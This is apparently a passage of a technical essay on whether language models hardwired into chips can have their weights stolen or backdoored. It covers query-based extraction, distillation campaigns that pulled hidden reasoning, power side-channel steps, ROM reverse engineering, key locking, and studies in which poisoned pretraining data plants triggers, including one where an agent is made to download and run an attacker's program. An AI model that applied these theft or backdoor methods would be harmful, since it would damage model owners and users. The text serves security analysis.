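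Li's design may allow a way around this, because the host supplies a new attention result at every layer. Transformers normally add each step's input to its output and rescale the numbers to a standard size before the next multiplication. If the chip does both, the host could send an attention result with one enormous number in it. The feed-forward step would add comparatively little, so after rescaling, the next layer would receive nearly a unit vector. Repeating this at all 32 layers would expose the model's query, key and value matrices, which hold nearly a quarter of its weights. The method would fail if the chip's 8-bit activations cut off large numbers. Li doesn't describe these details, so it is impossible to say whether it would work.

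The attacker would still have to recover the feed-forward matrices, which make up most of the model. But an attacker who knew the next layer's matrices could work backwards from its keys and values to the exact output of the feed-forward step before it. The attacker could then solve for the feed-forward step in each of the 32 layers separately, which is much easier than solving for all 32 layers at once.

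The HNLPU exposes less to the host, but its external memory holds the embeddings and the overflow from the KV cache, which could leak weights. The first layer's keys and values are a fixed matrix multiplied by rescaled embeddings. Someone who could read the embeddings and the first layer's keys and values from memory for 2,880 tokens could solve for the matrix, as long as the embeddings were sufficiently different from each other. They would not need to be unit vectors. To prevent this, the maker could encrypt the external memory or keep the first layer's cache on the chip.

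### What ordinary queries reveal

A remote user sees only words, or at most the probabilities of a few words. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that even this could expose one matrix of a commercial model. They targeted the last one, which turns the model's final activations into a score for every possible next token:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

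Here *p* is the prompt, *g*(*p*) is the list of final activations and *z* is the list of scores. In Llama-2-7B, *z* has 32,000 entries but *g*(*p*) has only 4,096. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of *W*, whatever prompts the attacker tries.

In a toy model with three tokens and one activation, *W* might be the single column (2, 1, 3). If one prompt gives the scores (2, 1, 3) and another gives (4, 2, 6), the second list is twice the first, so the attacker learns that the model has one final activation. The attacker also learns *W*, except for its scale, because a column of (4, 2, 6) with activations half as large would give identical scores. The same method works with 4,096 activations, although more than the scale of *W* stays ambiguous. After slightly more than 4,096 prompts, every new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones.

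Commercial services reported only a short list of probabilities, but they let users add up to 100 to the scores of chosen tokens, which could push any token into that list. Carlini and colleagues did this for token after token and corrected for the added amount to reconstruct the full lists of scores. They recovered the whole last matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the number of final activations in GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the work, and both OpenAI and Google later changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

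Those models are long out of date, and the attack reached only the last layer. Researchers had already extracted whole networks through queries, but only small ones with simple structures. Carlini and colleagues explain why those methods fail on language models. An attacker can send only whole tokens, not slightly altered numbers, and gets back answers of limited precision. The attention steps also have a structure the methods can't handle, and the models are orders of magnitude larger.

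Li's chip would bring the problem back in a simpler form because it sends the host all 32,000 scores for every token. Carlini and colleagues treat this level of access as a teaching example, since they knew of no commercial service that offered it. In Llama-2-7B, the last matrix is as large as the embedding table, about 2% of the model. A chip that chooses each token internally and returns only its choice gives an attacker much less information.

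### Copying behaviour instead of weights

Most thieves don't need the exact numbers. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives each possible next token the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and the student gives it *q<sub>i</sub>*, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher reveals only its chosen word, the student treats that word as having probability 1 and needs more examples. The student's weights may be completely different from the teacher's, and it can even have a different design.

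Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but in 2026 they reported that competitors were also distilling their models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account would not have looked very unusual.

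In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies hid behind resellers and proxy services known as transfer stations, and switched routes when a provider blocked one.

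The most valuable material is the model's reasoning, which it produces before its final answer and which laboratories usually hide. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had been trying to extract this reasoning since early July. The operators manipulated their conversations with the model so that it repeated its hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

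Defences against distillation have improved. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in an internal test, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time and from GPT-6.2 Astra, with its newer safeguards, 0.2% of the time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

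Fixing the weights in hardware doesn't make distillation any harder, and selling the chips could make it considerably easier. Many defences against distillation, such as banning accounts and blocking proxies, require the company to monitor users through a service, which it can't do with a chip on somebody's desk. Some training against revealing hidden reasoning would remain in the weights. At 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 could produce about 1.5 billion tokens a day, so a few days of output would match the "billions of tokens" in the agencies' advisory. This matters only for a chip with an unpublished model, and its maker could limit the speed or sell access only through a service, as Taalas does now.

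### How power use reveals a weight

Someone who has the chip can also measure it while it runs. A digital circuit uses most of its power when signals switch between 0 and 1, so its power use depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. Correlation power analysis uses this to test guesses about a secret number. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe roughly these steps:

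1. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a power trace, a graph of power over time, for each.
2. The attacker lines up the traces so that the same point in each corresponds to the same multiplication.
3. For one weight, the attacker takes every possible value in turn and calculates what the result would be for each input. The usual prediction is that power rises with the number of ones in the result's binary form.
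4. The attacker compares each set of predictions with the measurements. The guess that fits best is probably the real weight.
5. With that weight known, the attacker can predict the next intermediate result and move on to the next weight.

To measure the fit between predictions *h<sub>i</sub>* and power readings *m<sub>i</sub>*, the attacker computes the correlation, where a bar marks an average:

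$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and, with enough traces, close to 0 for an unrelated guess. The table shows an invented example in which the real weight is 5. For the input 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the prediction for weight 5 is four ones.

| Input | Measured power | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if the weight is 5 | Ones if the weight is 7 |
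|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 8.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 6.9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Correlation | | −0.89 | 0.996 | −0.81 |

Real measurements are far noisier than this, so an attacker needs many more of them. Averaging *n* traces divides random noise by the square root of *n*. If the noise in one trace is 100 times as large as the signal, averaging a million traces reduces it to a tenth of the signal.

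A hardwired chip keeps the same weights for life, so an attacker can combine measurements taken over many months. A bank card, by contrast, can switch to a new secret key after a certain number of uses, which makes the old measurements worthless. Every chip made from the same masks also has the same weights, so an attacker can ruin one while practising and continue on another. An ordinary server that runs one model for a year has much the same weakness, but its operator can change how the software handles the weights.

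### What attackers have recovered so far

Some side-channel attacks need the victim to run software on a processor that the attacker shares or controls. Cache Telepathy, an attack described by Mohammadi and colleagues, tracks which parts of a processor's shared cache a network uses. It reduced the possible structures of an image classifier, VGG-16, from 5.4 trillion to 16. *DNN Latency Sequencing*, a paper by Park, Kong and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, describes an attack on networks inside SGX, Intel's protected zone for programs. The researchers interrupted the processor after nearly every instruction and timed each one. From the timings they recovered the number, type and settings of the layers with 93.6–97.3% accuracy, depending on the software library, but not the weights.

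Neither attack has an obvious counterpart on a chip whose arithmetic uses no instructions and no shared cache. Hardwiring also keeps the base weights off external memory connections, where attackers have worked out the structure of networks running on conventional accelerators even when the data was encrypted. But an attacker may not need to work out the structure, because many commercial models use a well-known one, and in Li's design the layers are visible to the host anyway.

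Recovering the weights themselves has usually required physical access. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used power and electromagnetic measurements on small networks running on microcontrollers, the simple processors found in household devices. They recovered the number of layers and neurons, the non-linear functions and the weights. Once they knew the structure, they could also recover the network's input from a single measurement.

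In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) recovered weights from three kinds of microcontroller using only timing and simple power readings, taken with an oscilloscope and a small resistor in the power line. On one of these, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero took longer for negative numbers than for positive ones. They set all but one of a neuron's inputs to zero, then raised the remaining input from 0 to 255 and watched for the change in timing. In their example, the change came at 196. At that point the input multiplied by its weight *w* roughly cancels the neuron's fixed offset *b*, so 196*w* + *b* ≈ 0, which gives the ratio of *w* to *b*. The time taken by individual multiplications revealed most of the remaining detail. Together, these measurements recovered all five of the example neuron's weights to within 1%, apart from a common scale factor.

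This method probably wouldn't work on a hardwired chip. At least in the published designs, Li's circuits and the HNLPU's do the same work in the same number of clock cycles whatever the numbers are. If a maker saved power by skipping zeros, timing might leak information again.

The test that comes closest to a modern AI chip was done on GPUs. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) placed an electromagnetic probe near the processors of two small NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which are used in products such as cameras and drones. They targeted a version of EfficientNet, a widely used image classifier, and already knew its structure.

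On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. Collecting the traces took ten days, aligning them took one or two more, and each 16-bit weight then took six minutes to compute. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer, which had 8-bit weights. Measurement took only a day, but they couldn't continue to the second layer because the chip adds four products at a time there. An attacker has to guess all four weights together, from 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) combinations. The researchers estimated that extracting the full network was beyond their computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

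### Would it work on billions of weights?

The HC1 holds over 800,000 times as many weights as Horvath's team recovered from the Jetson Nano. At five minutes per weight, the rate for 8-bit weights, the calculations would take one graphics card about 76,000 years. The work can be split across many cards, so a very large data centre could in theory finish in about a year, but only if every other part of the attack worked.

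The published experiments support Computer Architecture Today's view that existing side channels can't extract a model of this size, though few people seem to have tried. Mohammadi and colleagues describe transformers as largely unexplored in this field, where most studies concern image classifiers.

One reason for doubt is parallelism. A microcontroller does one multiplication at a time, so its power trace shows them one after another. A hardwired chip does a huge number at once, and a power reading covers them all. If *N* circuits contribute equally and independently, the correlation between the total and any one of them is about

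$$r\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

As a rule of thumb, detecting a correlation *r* takes 20/*r*<sup>2</sup> traces, which is 20*N* when *N* circuits work at once. For a million circuits, that is 20 million traces, the same as the largest number Horvath's team needed.

If each token gives one trace, the HC1 could supply 20 million traces in about 20 minutes. At a billion samples a second and one byte per sample, they would fill about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The same traces could be used for every weight in the model. The 20 million figure ignores noise from the measuring equipment, which might increase the number of traces needed many times over. But a small electromagnetic probe picks up mainly the circuits beneath it, which would reduce *N*.

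Parallelism alone has failed to protect another kind of chip. *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on an encryption circuit of 161,000 gates that carries out all its rounds at once. Standard correlation analysis failed, finding a correlation of about 0.11 that could have been chance. The AI agent running the experiment then subtracted a baseline trace, which removed much of the background from the other rounds, and the correlation rose above 0.318 for all the targeted bytes. The circuit is tiny compared with the HC1, and the attack targeted only 16 bytes, so the result is a reason not to rely on parallelism alone, but it doesn't show that a language model could be stolen this way.

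The attacker's limited control over the inputs may be a bigger obstacle. When an NVIDIA chip combined four weights in a fully connected layer, Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero and recovered the remaining weight. The user of a language model can't do that, because each token brings in thousands of non-zero numbers at once. If the embeddings are secret, the attacker doesn't know those numbers either. Li's design removes this obstacle by letting the host send any numbers, and the HNLPU weakens it by keeping the embeddings in external memory.

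Errors also build up from one layer to the next. To attack the second layer, the attacker needs to know its inputs, which depend on every weight in the first. A few wrong weights in the first layer make the attacker's predictions for the second less accurate, and a language model has dozens of layers.

Low precision helps an attacker because each weight has fewer possible values. A 16-bit weight has tens of thousands of plausible values, but a 4-bit weight has only 16. Four 4-bit weights have 65,536 combinations, compared with 4.3 billion for four 8-bit weights. Mohammadi and colleagues note that power analysis is especially effective against quantised networks for this reason. Nearly all hardwired designs quantise heavily to save space, which makes their weights easier to guess, although these designs also make the measurements harder.

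A thief could also recover only coarse facts about the weights, such as their signs or which ones are zero, and then train a copy that fits them, as Computer Architecture Today suggests. The owner of a hardwired chip could combine these facts with as many question-and-answer pairs as the chip can produce. Nobody has shown how much the facts would help in copying a large language model, so for now distillation alone looks like the cheaper method.

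### Masking, noise and their cost

The standard defence against power analysis is masking, which mixes the data with random numbers that the attacker doesn't know. A matrix multiplication makes this fairly simple. The chip picks a random list *r*, processes *x* − *r* and *r* separately, and adds the results:

$$W(x-r)+Wr=Wx$$

If the weight is 7, the input is 5 and the random number is 3, the chip splits the input into 2 and 3, computes 7 × 2 = 14 and 7 × 3 = 21, and adds the results to get 35. The attacker knows the input was 5, but the circuit never multiplies by 5, so the attacker's predictions no longer match the measurements. On a conventional processor, software can also split each weight into two random parts and change the split every time. A hardwired chip can't do this with its base weights, so it has to mask the activations.

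Li estimates that masking and added noise would increase the chip's area and power use by 10–20%. That seems low for complete masking, which requires doing every matrix multiplication twice. A chip like the HC1 could do the two multiplications one after the other, but this would cut its speed by about half. The non-linear steps are harder to mask, because applying them to each half of a masked value and adding the results gives the wrong answer, so they need special circuits that take up more space.

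Adding noise is easier. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a design that does it with a ring oscillator, a small circuit that switches continually. Li puts the cost of power noise and an irregular clock at $2–5 per chip. But doubling the noise only quadruples the number of traces an attacker needs, and because the weights don't change, the attacker can keep collecting them. If 20 million traces take 20 minutes to produce, 80 million take 80 minutes.

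Another defence is to shuffle the order of the multiplications, so that the attacker can't tell which part of a trace belongs to which weight. *BlackJack* (2023) presents hardware that does this for small devices and repeats the *CSI Neural Network* attack against it. The recovered weights gave a much less accurate network than those recovered without shuffling. A hardwired chip that reads its ROM row by row could vary the order of the rows. Li's chip, with a separate circuit for every weight, has no order to shuffle within a layer.

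Balanced logic makes every operation switch the same number of bits, so power use no longer depends on the data. It needs extra circuitry throughout the chip, which is a serious problem for designs that already fill the largest area a foundry can print. Metal shielding blocks electromagnetic emissions and hardly affects speed, but someone who owns the device can remove it.

When Horvath's team reported their attack, NVIDIA acknowledged it and recommended that users prevent physical access to the boards. A data centre can follow that advice, but a company that sells hardwired models inside consumer products can't, because its customers have the chips.

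## Can the weights be read from the silicon itself?

Somebody who owns a chip can also take it apart. Specialist laboratories strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and work out the circuit from the pictures. A model in ordinary memory is lost when the power goes off, but a hardwired chip keeps its weights when unplugged, so a thief can take as long as necessary to examine it.

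### How to photograph a circuit

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 187 research papers on this kind of work. The usual method runs as follows:

1. Acid dissolves the plastic package and leaves the bare piece of silicon, called the die.
2. The analysts cut through one die to see how thick each layer is and what it consists of. This destroys the die.
3. On another die, they etch or polish away the top layer and stop before they damage the one below. The surface has to stay flat all the way across.
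4. An electron microscope photographs the exposed layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for each layer.
5. Software stitches the tiles into one picture per layer and lines up the layers.
6. Software identifies the wires, contacts and transistors, and people correct its mistakes.

Torrance and James, in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, describe how the company Chipworks reverse-engineered chips for patent lawyers and manufacturers. Its microscopes could photograph a whole layer overnight, in thousands of pictures. Removing the layers took more skill, and a modern laboratory needed over a hundred recipes for different materials. Chipmakers now polish each layer of copper wiring very flat, which makes the mask pattern easier to recover, according to New Electronics' *Chip design discovery is easier than you think*.

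### Reading a mask ROM

A ROM is much easier to read than ordinary logic, where analysts have to identify every gate and follow every wire. It repeats the same cell many times, so they only need to check one feature in each. In the old ROM chip shown in *Two dies in one package* (2021), each 1 appears as an oval bubble and each 0 as a gap. Enthusiasts have recovered programs from old arcade and console chips this way for years.

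The method also works on more modern chips. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) describes reading the ROM of an AMD Sempron processor made on a 130-nanometre process. The ROM holds 90 kilobytes of microcode, the internal instructions that carry out the processor's more complex commands. Each cell has a contact on either its left or its right side, and software turned the contact positions into ones and zeros. The researchers could ignore damage to the rest of the die. They estimated that analysing the whole processor would have taken several months.

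Researchers then have to put the bits in the right order. In the Sempron, every other column is inverted, and each 64-bit instruction is spread over several blocks. Even after decoding this layout, the researchers couldn't tell which instruction belonged to which address. A follow-up paper, *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020), worked out that mapping.

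Lanieri (2019), in *Reverse engineering and analytic code extraction*, solved the same problem on a high-security chip by reconstructing the ROM's address circuit. Lanieri simulated the circuit, fed it every possible address and recorded the outputs. The work took under three months and cost about €30,000, including machines and expertise. Lanieri was an intern with no experience of reverse engineering, though the security company Texplained supplied the equipment and guidance. The contents were encrypted, and Lanieri's colleagues were still reconstructing the rest of the processor to find the decryption circuit, which they expected to have within a month.

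### How long would a language model take?

No one has published an attempt to read a hardwired language model this way, and there is little reason to try it on the HC1, because its Llama weights are already public. The HC1 is still a useful guide to how much work it would take to read an unpublished model from a chip.

The HC1 measures 815 square millimetres. If each pixel covers 10 by 10 nanometres, one layer needs

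$$\frac{815\ \text{mm}^2}{(10\ \text{nm})^2}\approx 8.15\times10^{12}\ \text{pixels}$$

At 10 million pixels a second, that takes about nine and a half days. The pictures would fill 8 terabytes at one byte per pixel, and each weight would get about 1,000 pixels (32 by 32). Lanieri's tiles overlapped by about 20%, and doing that in both directions would make the job take roughly 50% longer.

The table gives the time on one microscope without overlap. It assumes that the analysts need only the metal layers that hold the weights.

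| Chip | 20 nm pixels | 10 nm pixels | 5 nm pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, two layers | 5 days | 19 days | 75 days |
| HNLPU, four layers on each of 16 chips | 5 months | 20 months | 6.7 years |

Because all copies of a chip hold the same weights, a thief could use several microscopes to image different parts of the chip on different copies at the same time. Microscope time is therefore unlikely to stop a well-funded thief.

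Preparing the chip could be more difficult. The HC1 holds at least 3 gigabytes of weights, over 30,000 times as much as the Sempron's microcode ROM, and analysts would have to keep the surface flat across almost the whole die. Most of the papers in Karadağ's survey deal with processes between 180 and 28 nanometres, and only four cover FinFETs, the type of transistor in the HC1's 6-nanometre process. But published research probably understates what is possible, since most practical work of this kind is done for national security and to check supply chains.

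The thief also needs several chips to cut up. They are easy to get if they are in consumer products. If they are in a data centre, as the HC1 is, somebody has to remove cards from the servers without the operator noticing.

### Are weights in the wiring easier to read?

Upper metal layers are easier to reach than transistors, and their features are usually larger. The machines that print the HNLPU's weight layers make lines 40–45 nanometres wide, compared with 13 nanometres for those that print the lowest layers, according to *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. An image at 20 nanometres per pixel would have about two pixels across each line in the weight layers, which is barely enough. The analysts could stop after those layers, without imaging the finest wiring.

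The analysts would have more to work out from the pictures, though. In the HNLPU, a weight depends on which of 16 regions a wire reaches, so they have to follow each wire from layer to layer. If two wires wrongly appear to touch, they may misread both weights, whereas a speck of dust over one cell in a ROM affects the reading of only that cell.

The HC1 might look more like the Sempron's ROM. If Taalas uses the method suggested by its patent filing, each cell would have a connection in one of 16 positions instead of one of two. Public reports don't reveal which two metal layers differ between models. A forum post, *An ASIC is custom silicon, no?*, quotes an EE Times article that says the masks for those two layers set both the weights and the path of data through the chip. Pictures of the layers might therefore reveal much of the model's structure too.

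Weights in the transistors would be harder to read, particularly if they depended on doping, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Torrance and James use scanning capacitance microscopy to see doping. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) describes the equipment as expensive and hard to rent, and preparing a whole memory array for it as extremely difficult. But a maker who hid weights in the transistors would need new masks for those layers for every model.

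The HC1 could also help someone attack a later chip. Because its model is public, a thief could photograph an HC1, compare the pictures with the published weights and learn how Taalas arranges and encodes them. The match wouldn't be exact, since Taalas has quantised the weights, but billions of examples should be enough to work out the scheme. If a later chip with a secret model used the same layout, the thief could read its weights without having to decipher the layout first. Taalas could prevent this by changing the layout between products.

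### How many mistakes can a stolen model survive?

Dust, scratches and uneven polishing make some reading errors almost certain. Suppose the analysts misread one weight in 10,000. An eight-billion-weight model would then have 800,000 wrong weights. They could reduce this by reading three chips and taking the majority value for each weight. If *p* is the chance of an error in one reading and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two readings are wrong is

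$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 3p^2$$

With *p* at one in 10,000, about 240 wrong weights remain. Chipworks analysts did something similar on one project, tracing the whole circuit twice and comparing the results. Repeated readings don't help with mistakes that affect every copy in the same way, such as overlooking an inverted column. But those mistakes follow a pattern and would probably ruin the model's output, so the thief would know to look for them.

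A language model can probably tolerate many scattered errors. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that removing a quarter of the layers from Llama2-13B lowers its performance only slightly. But a few weights matter far more than the rest. In Llama-7B, suppressing six outliers (unusually large values) does more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. Scale factors matter too, because an error in one affects a whole group of weights.

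A thief could repair the damage from reading errors by photographing the most important areas again, or by briefly training the recovered model on the original chip's answers. The copy doesn't need to be perfect, though no published test shows how many reading errors a heavily quantised language model can tolerate.

### Does extraction really cost $50,000?

Li claims that the Immutable Tensor Architecture raises the cost of extracting a model from $2,000 to over $50,000. The $2,000 is for using software to copy the weights from an ordinary computer. A chart in the same paper instead puts this cost at $1,000, and the detailed comparison gives an equipment cost of zero and a time of less than an hour.

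The $50,000 is also hard to reconcile with Li's other figures. Li expects physical extraction to take three to six months, but at Li's rental rates of $5,000 to $10,000 a day, $50,000 pays for only five to ten days. Renting for every working day would cost between $325,000 and $1.3 million. The actual cost should be lower, because much of the work is done at a computer after the microscope is no longer needed.

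For a chip the size of the HC1, 19 days of imaging would cost $95,000–190,000 at Li's rates. Lanieri mentions renting a focused ion beam for much less, €120 an hour. At that rate, 19 days on an electron microscope would cost about €54,000. Preparation, failed attempts and expert wages would be extra. Together with Lanieri's €30,000 for a far smaller ROM, these figures suggest that $50,000 is too low for a large modern chip, though perhaps not by much for someone with cheap access to equipment.

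The comparison with $2,000 is reasonable when the ordinary model would otherwise run on the thief's own computer. It makes the hardwired chip look better than it should when the alternative is a cloud service, because the thief would have to break into the service before copying anything. Selling a secret model on chips could make theft easier than keeping it in a well-guarded data centre.

The thief also pays for the extraction only once, because the decoded weights are an ordinary file that anyone can copy for free and run on a GPU. If 10,000 people used the result of a $500,000 extraction, it would cost $50 per person. Li argues that the expense is a practical deterrent for specialised models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, and recommends further protection for models that cost more than $50 million. That seems about right for a lone pirate, but a competitor or a government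 might find even a $5 million model worth extracting.

### Hiding the weights from the microscope

Smaller features won't protect a chip for long. Lanieri notes that electron microscopes can already resolve details below one nanometre. The remaining option is to make the microscope images misleading or incomplete. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) list camouflage and logic locking as such countermeasures in *CRESS*.

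A camouflaged cell looks as if it does one thing but does another. The designer might add a dummy contact that doesn't conduct, or change the doping under an ordinary-looking transistor. In a ROM, a convincing camouflaged cell makes a thief record the wrong bit. A few thousand placed at random would achieve little, because the copied model would probably still work with that many errors. The designer would have to camouflage a large share of the cells, or those that store the most important weights. A thief who learned to recognise the camouflaged cells could then correct every wrong bit, and the foundry would know about the camouflage from the start.

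Logic locking leaves part of a circuit's function out of the silicon, and a secret key supplies the missing part. NYU Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* (2017) presented a locked ARM processor that hangs unless its memory holds the right key. The laboratory published everything about the chip except the key and invited people to break it. It claimed that nobody could reverse-engineer such a chip, but that is true only if attackers can't find or deduce the key.

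Encrypting the weights in the ROM would hide them too, but the chip would have to decrypt every weight each time it used it. At the HC1's speed, that means decrypting about 50 terabytes a second. LLA, the method that Li and colleagues propose, is much cheaper because it scrambles only a small part of the model. It chooses one layer's feed-forward step and rearranges some of the numbers inside it. If *h* is the list of numbers, *W* the matrix that comes next and *K* the secret rearrangement, then

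$$Wh=(WK^{T})(Kh)$$

The maker stores *WK*<sup>T</sup>, and the chip uses the key to rearrange *h* to match. Suppose *h* is (10, 1) and *W* is (3, 5), so the correct result is 3 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 35. If the secret rearrangement is a swap, the maker stores (5, 3). With the right key, the chip swaps *h* to (1, 10) and gets 5 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 35. A thief who has the stored weights but not the key gets 5 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 53.

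LLA concentrates on the numbers that feed the outliers, so a wrong key makes the model useless. It first blends those numbers together so that a thief can't restore most of the performance by guessing a few important positions. A key of 7,168 bits adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

An attacker with a working chip can try to deduce the key. An older kind of locking flips the signs of selected numbers, with one key bit for each. The attacker replaces each bit with an adjustable value between −1 and 1, trains these values until the stolen model's answers match the working chip's, then rounds them to get the key. LLA reports that this attack on a sign-flipping scheme recovered every key bit for one of four test models.

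Rearrangement resisted attack better. The best attack returned at most 86% of the numbers to their places when LLA protected 256 of them, and at most 38% when it protected 8,192. However, each attack ran for at most two hours, and a real thief could spend months. The team also concedes that someone with enough computing power could train a replacement for the whole scrambled step. It tested the method on models with four to eight billion weights, for accelerators that load their weights from memory, and not on a hardwired chip.

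### Where to keep the key

Chips made from the same masks all have the same scrambled weights, so they all need the same unscrambling key. If the maker puts the key in mask ROM, a thief can photograph it along with the weights. Lanieri notes that secure chips with encrypted ROMs usually keep the key in the ROM itself.

Rewritable memory is not much safer. *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* cites methods that use an electron microscope to read flash memory and EEPROM, two kinds of memory that keep their contents without power. Chipworks used an easier method on a chip that kept its encryption keys in EEPROM. Its analysts worked out the circuit, changed one connection with a focused ion beam, and read the keys through the chip's test port.

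The maker could also send the key to each chip when it starts up, so that the key disappears when the power goes off. This would suit a data centre, but a consumer device would have to store the key somewhere or fetch it every time over a network, where an intruder might intercept it.

A key based on each chip's tiny manufacturing differences is harder to photograph, but it differs from one chip to the next. Each chip would therefore need an extra stored value, written after manufacture, to turn its own key into the shared key that unlocks the weights. A thief who extracted the shared key from one running chip, perhaps by power analysis, could unlock the weights on all the others.

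Even so, 7,168 bits are far easier to guard than 3 gigabytes of weights, and a tamper-resistant enclosure around the key could make theft much harder. But a replaceable key is a writable part of the chip that affects every answer, so an intruder who overwrote it could make the model useless without changing any weights. If the model is already public, as the HC1's is, its maker has no reason to accept that risk.

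## Can a backdoor get in before or during manufacture?

A hardwired chip keeps whatever weights its maker sent to the foundry, so nobody can train a backdoor out of it. An attacker who can't alter a finished chip therefore has a strong reason to tamper earlier, with the training data, the model file or the mask patterns.

One advantage of fixed weights is that the maker has to search only one set for backdoors, while a cloud service that keeps updating its model has to repeat the search after each update. There seems to be no published experiment that planted a backdoor in a hardwired language model.

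### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's total error on its examples. An attacker who can add examples puts a trigger *t* in each of them, followed by the behaviour *y*\* that the trigger should cause. Training then reduces

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\sum_{\text{poisoned}}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+t),\,y^{*}\big)$$

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the error on one example and *x* + *t* is an input that contains the trigger. The clean examples hardly ever include the trigger, so the model can reduce both sums at once. It learns to answer normally without the trigger and in the attacker's way with it. Ordinary tests measure only the first sum, so they don't reveal the backdoor.

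Language models learn most of what they know from web text, in a stage called pretraining, and anyone can put text on the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly the same as models get larger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount for a large model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

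With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents made up about 420,000, or 0.00016%.

Making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they poisoned that later stage using the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model family on the HC1. The model learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

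Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested directly whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name that a user's own files might contain, and the backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. In 32 attempts at each test request, the largest model, with four billion weights, issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on general benchmarks.

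These rates required poisoning 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents. The attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005%. It would also suit a hardwired chip unusually well, because the attacker can change the program on the website at any time, but the chip's owner can't change the weights that make the model fetch it.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning removes the effects of poisoned training data more easily from larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoned web discussions that made models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. That poison changed the models' general preferences and had no trigger. A response to a trigger may survive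 fine-tuning better, because clean examples rarely contain the trigger and so do little to weaken the response.

### Finding a sleeper agent before tape-out

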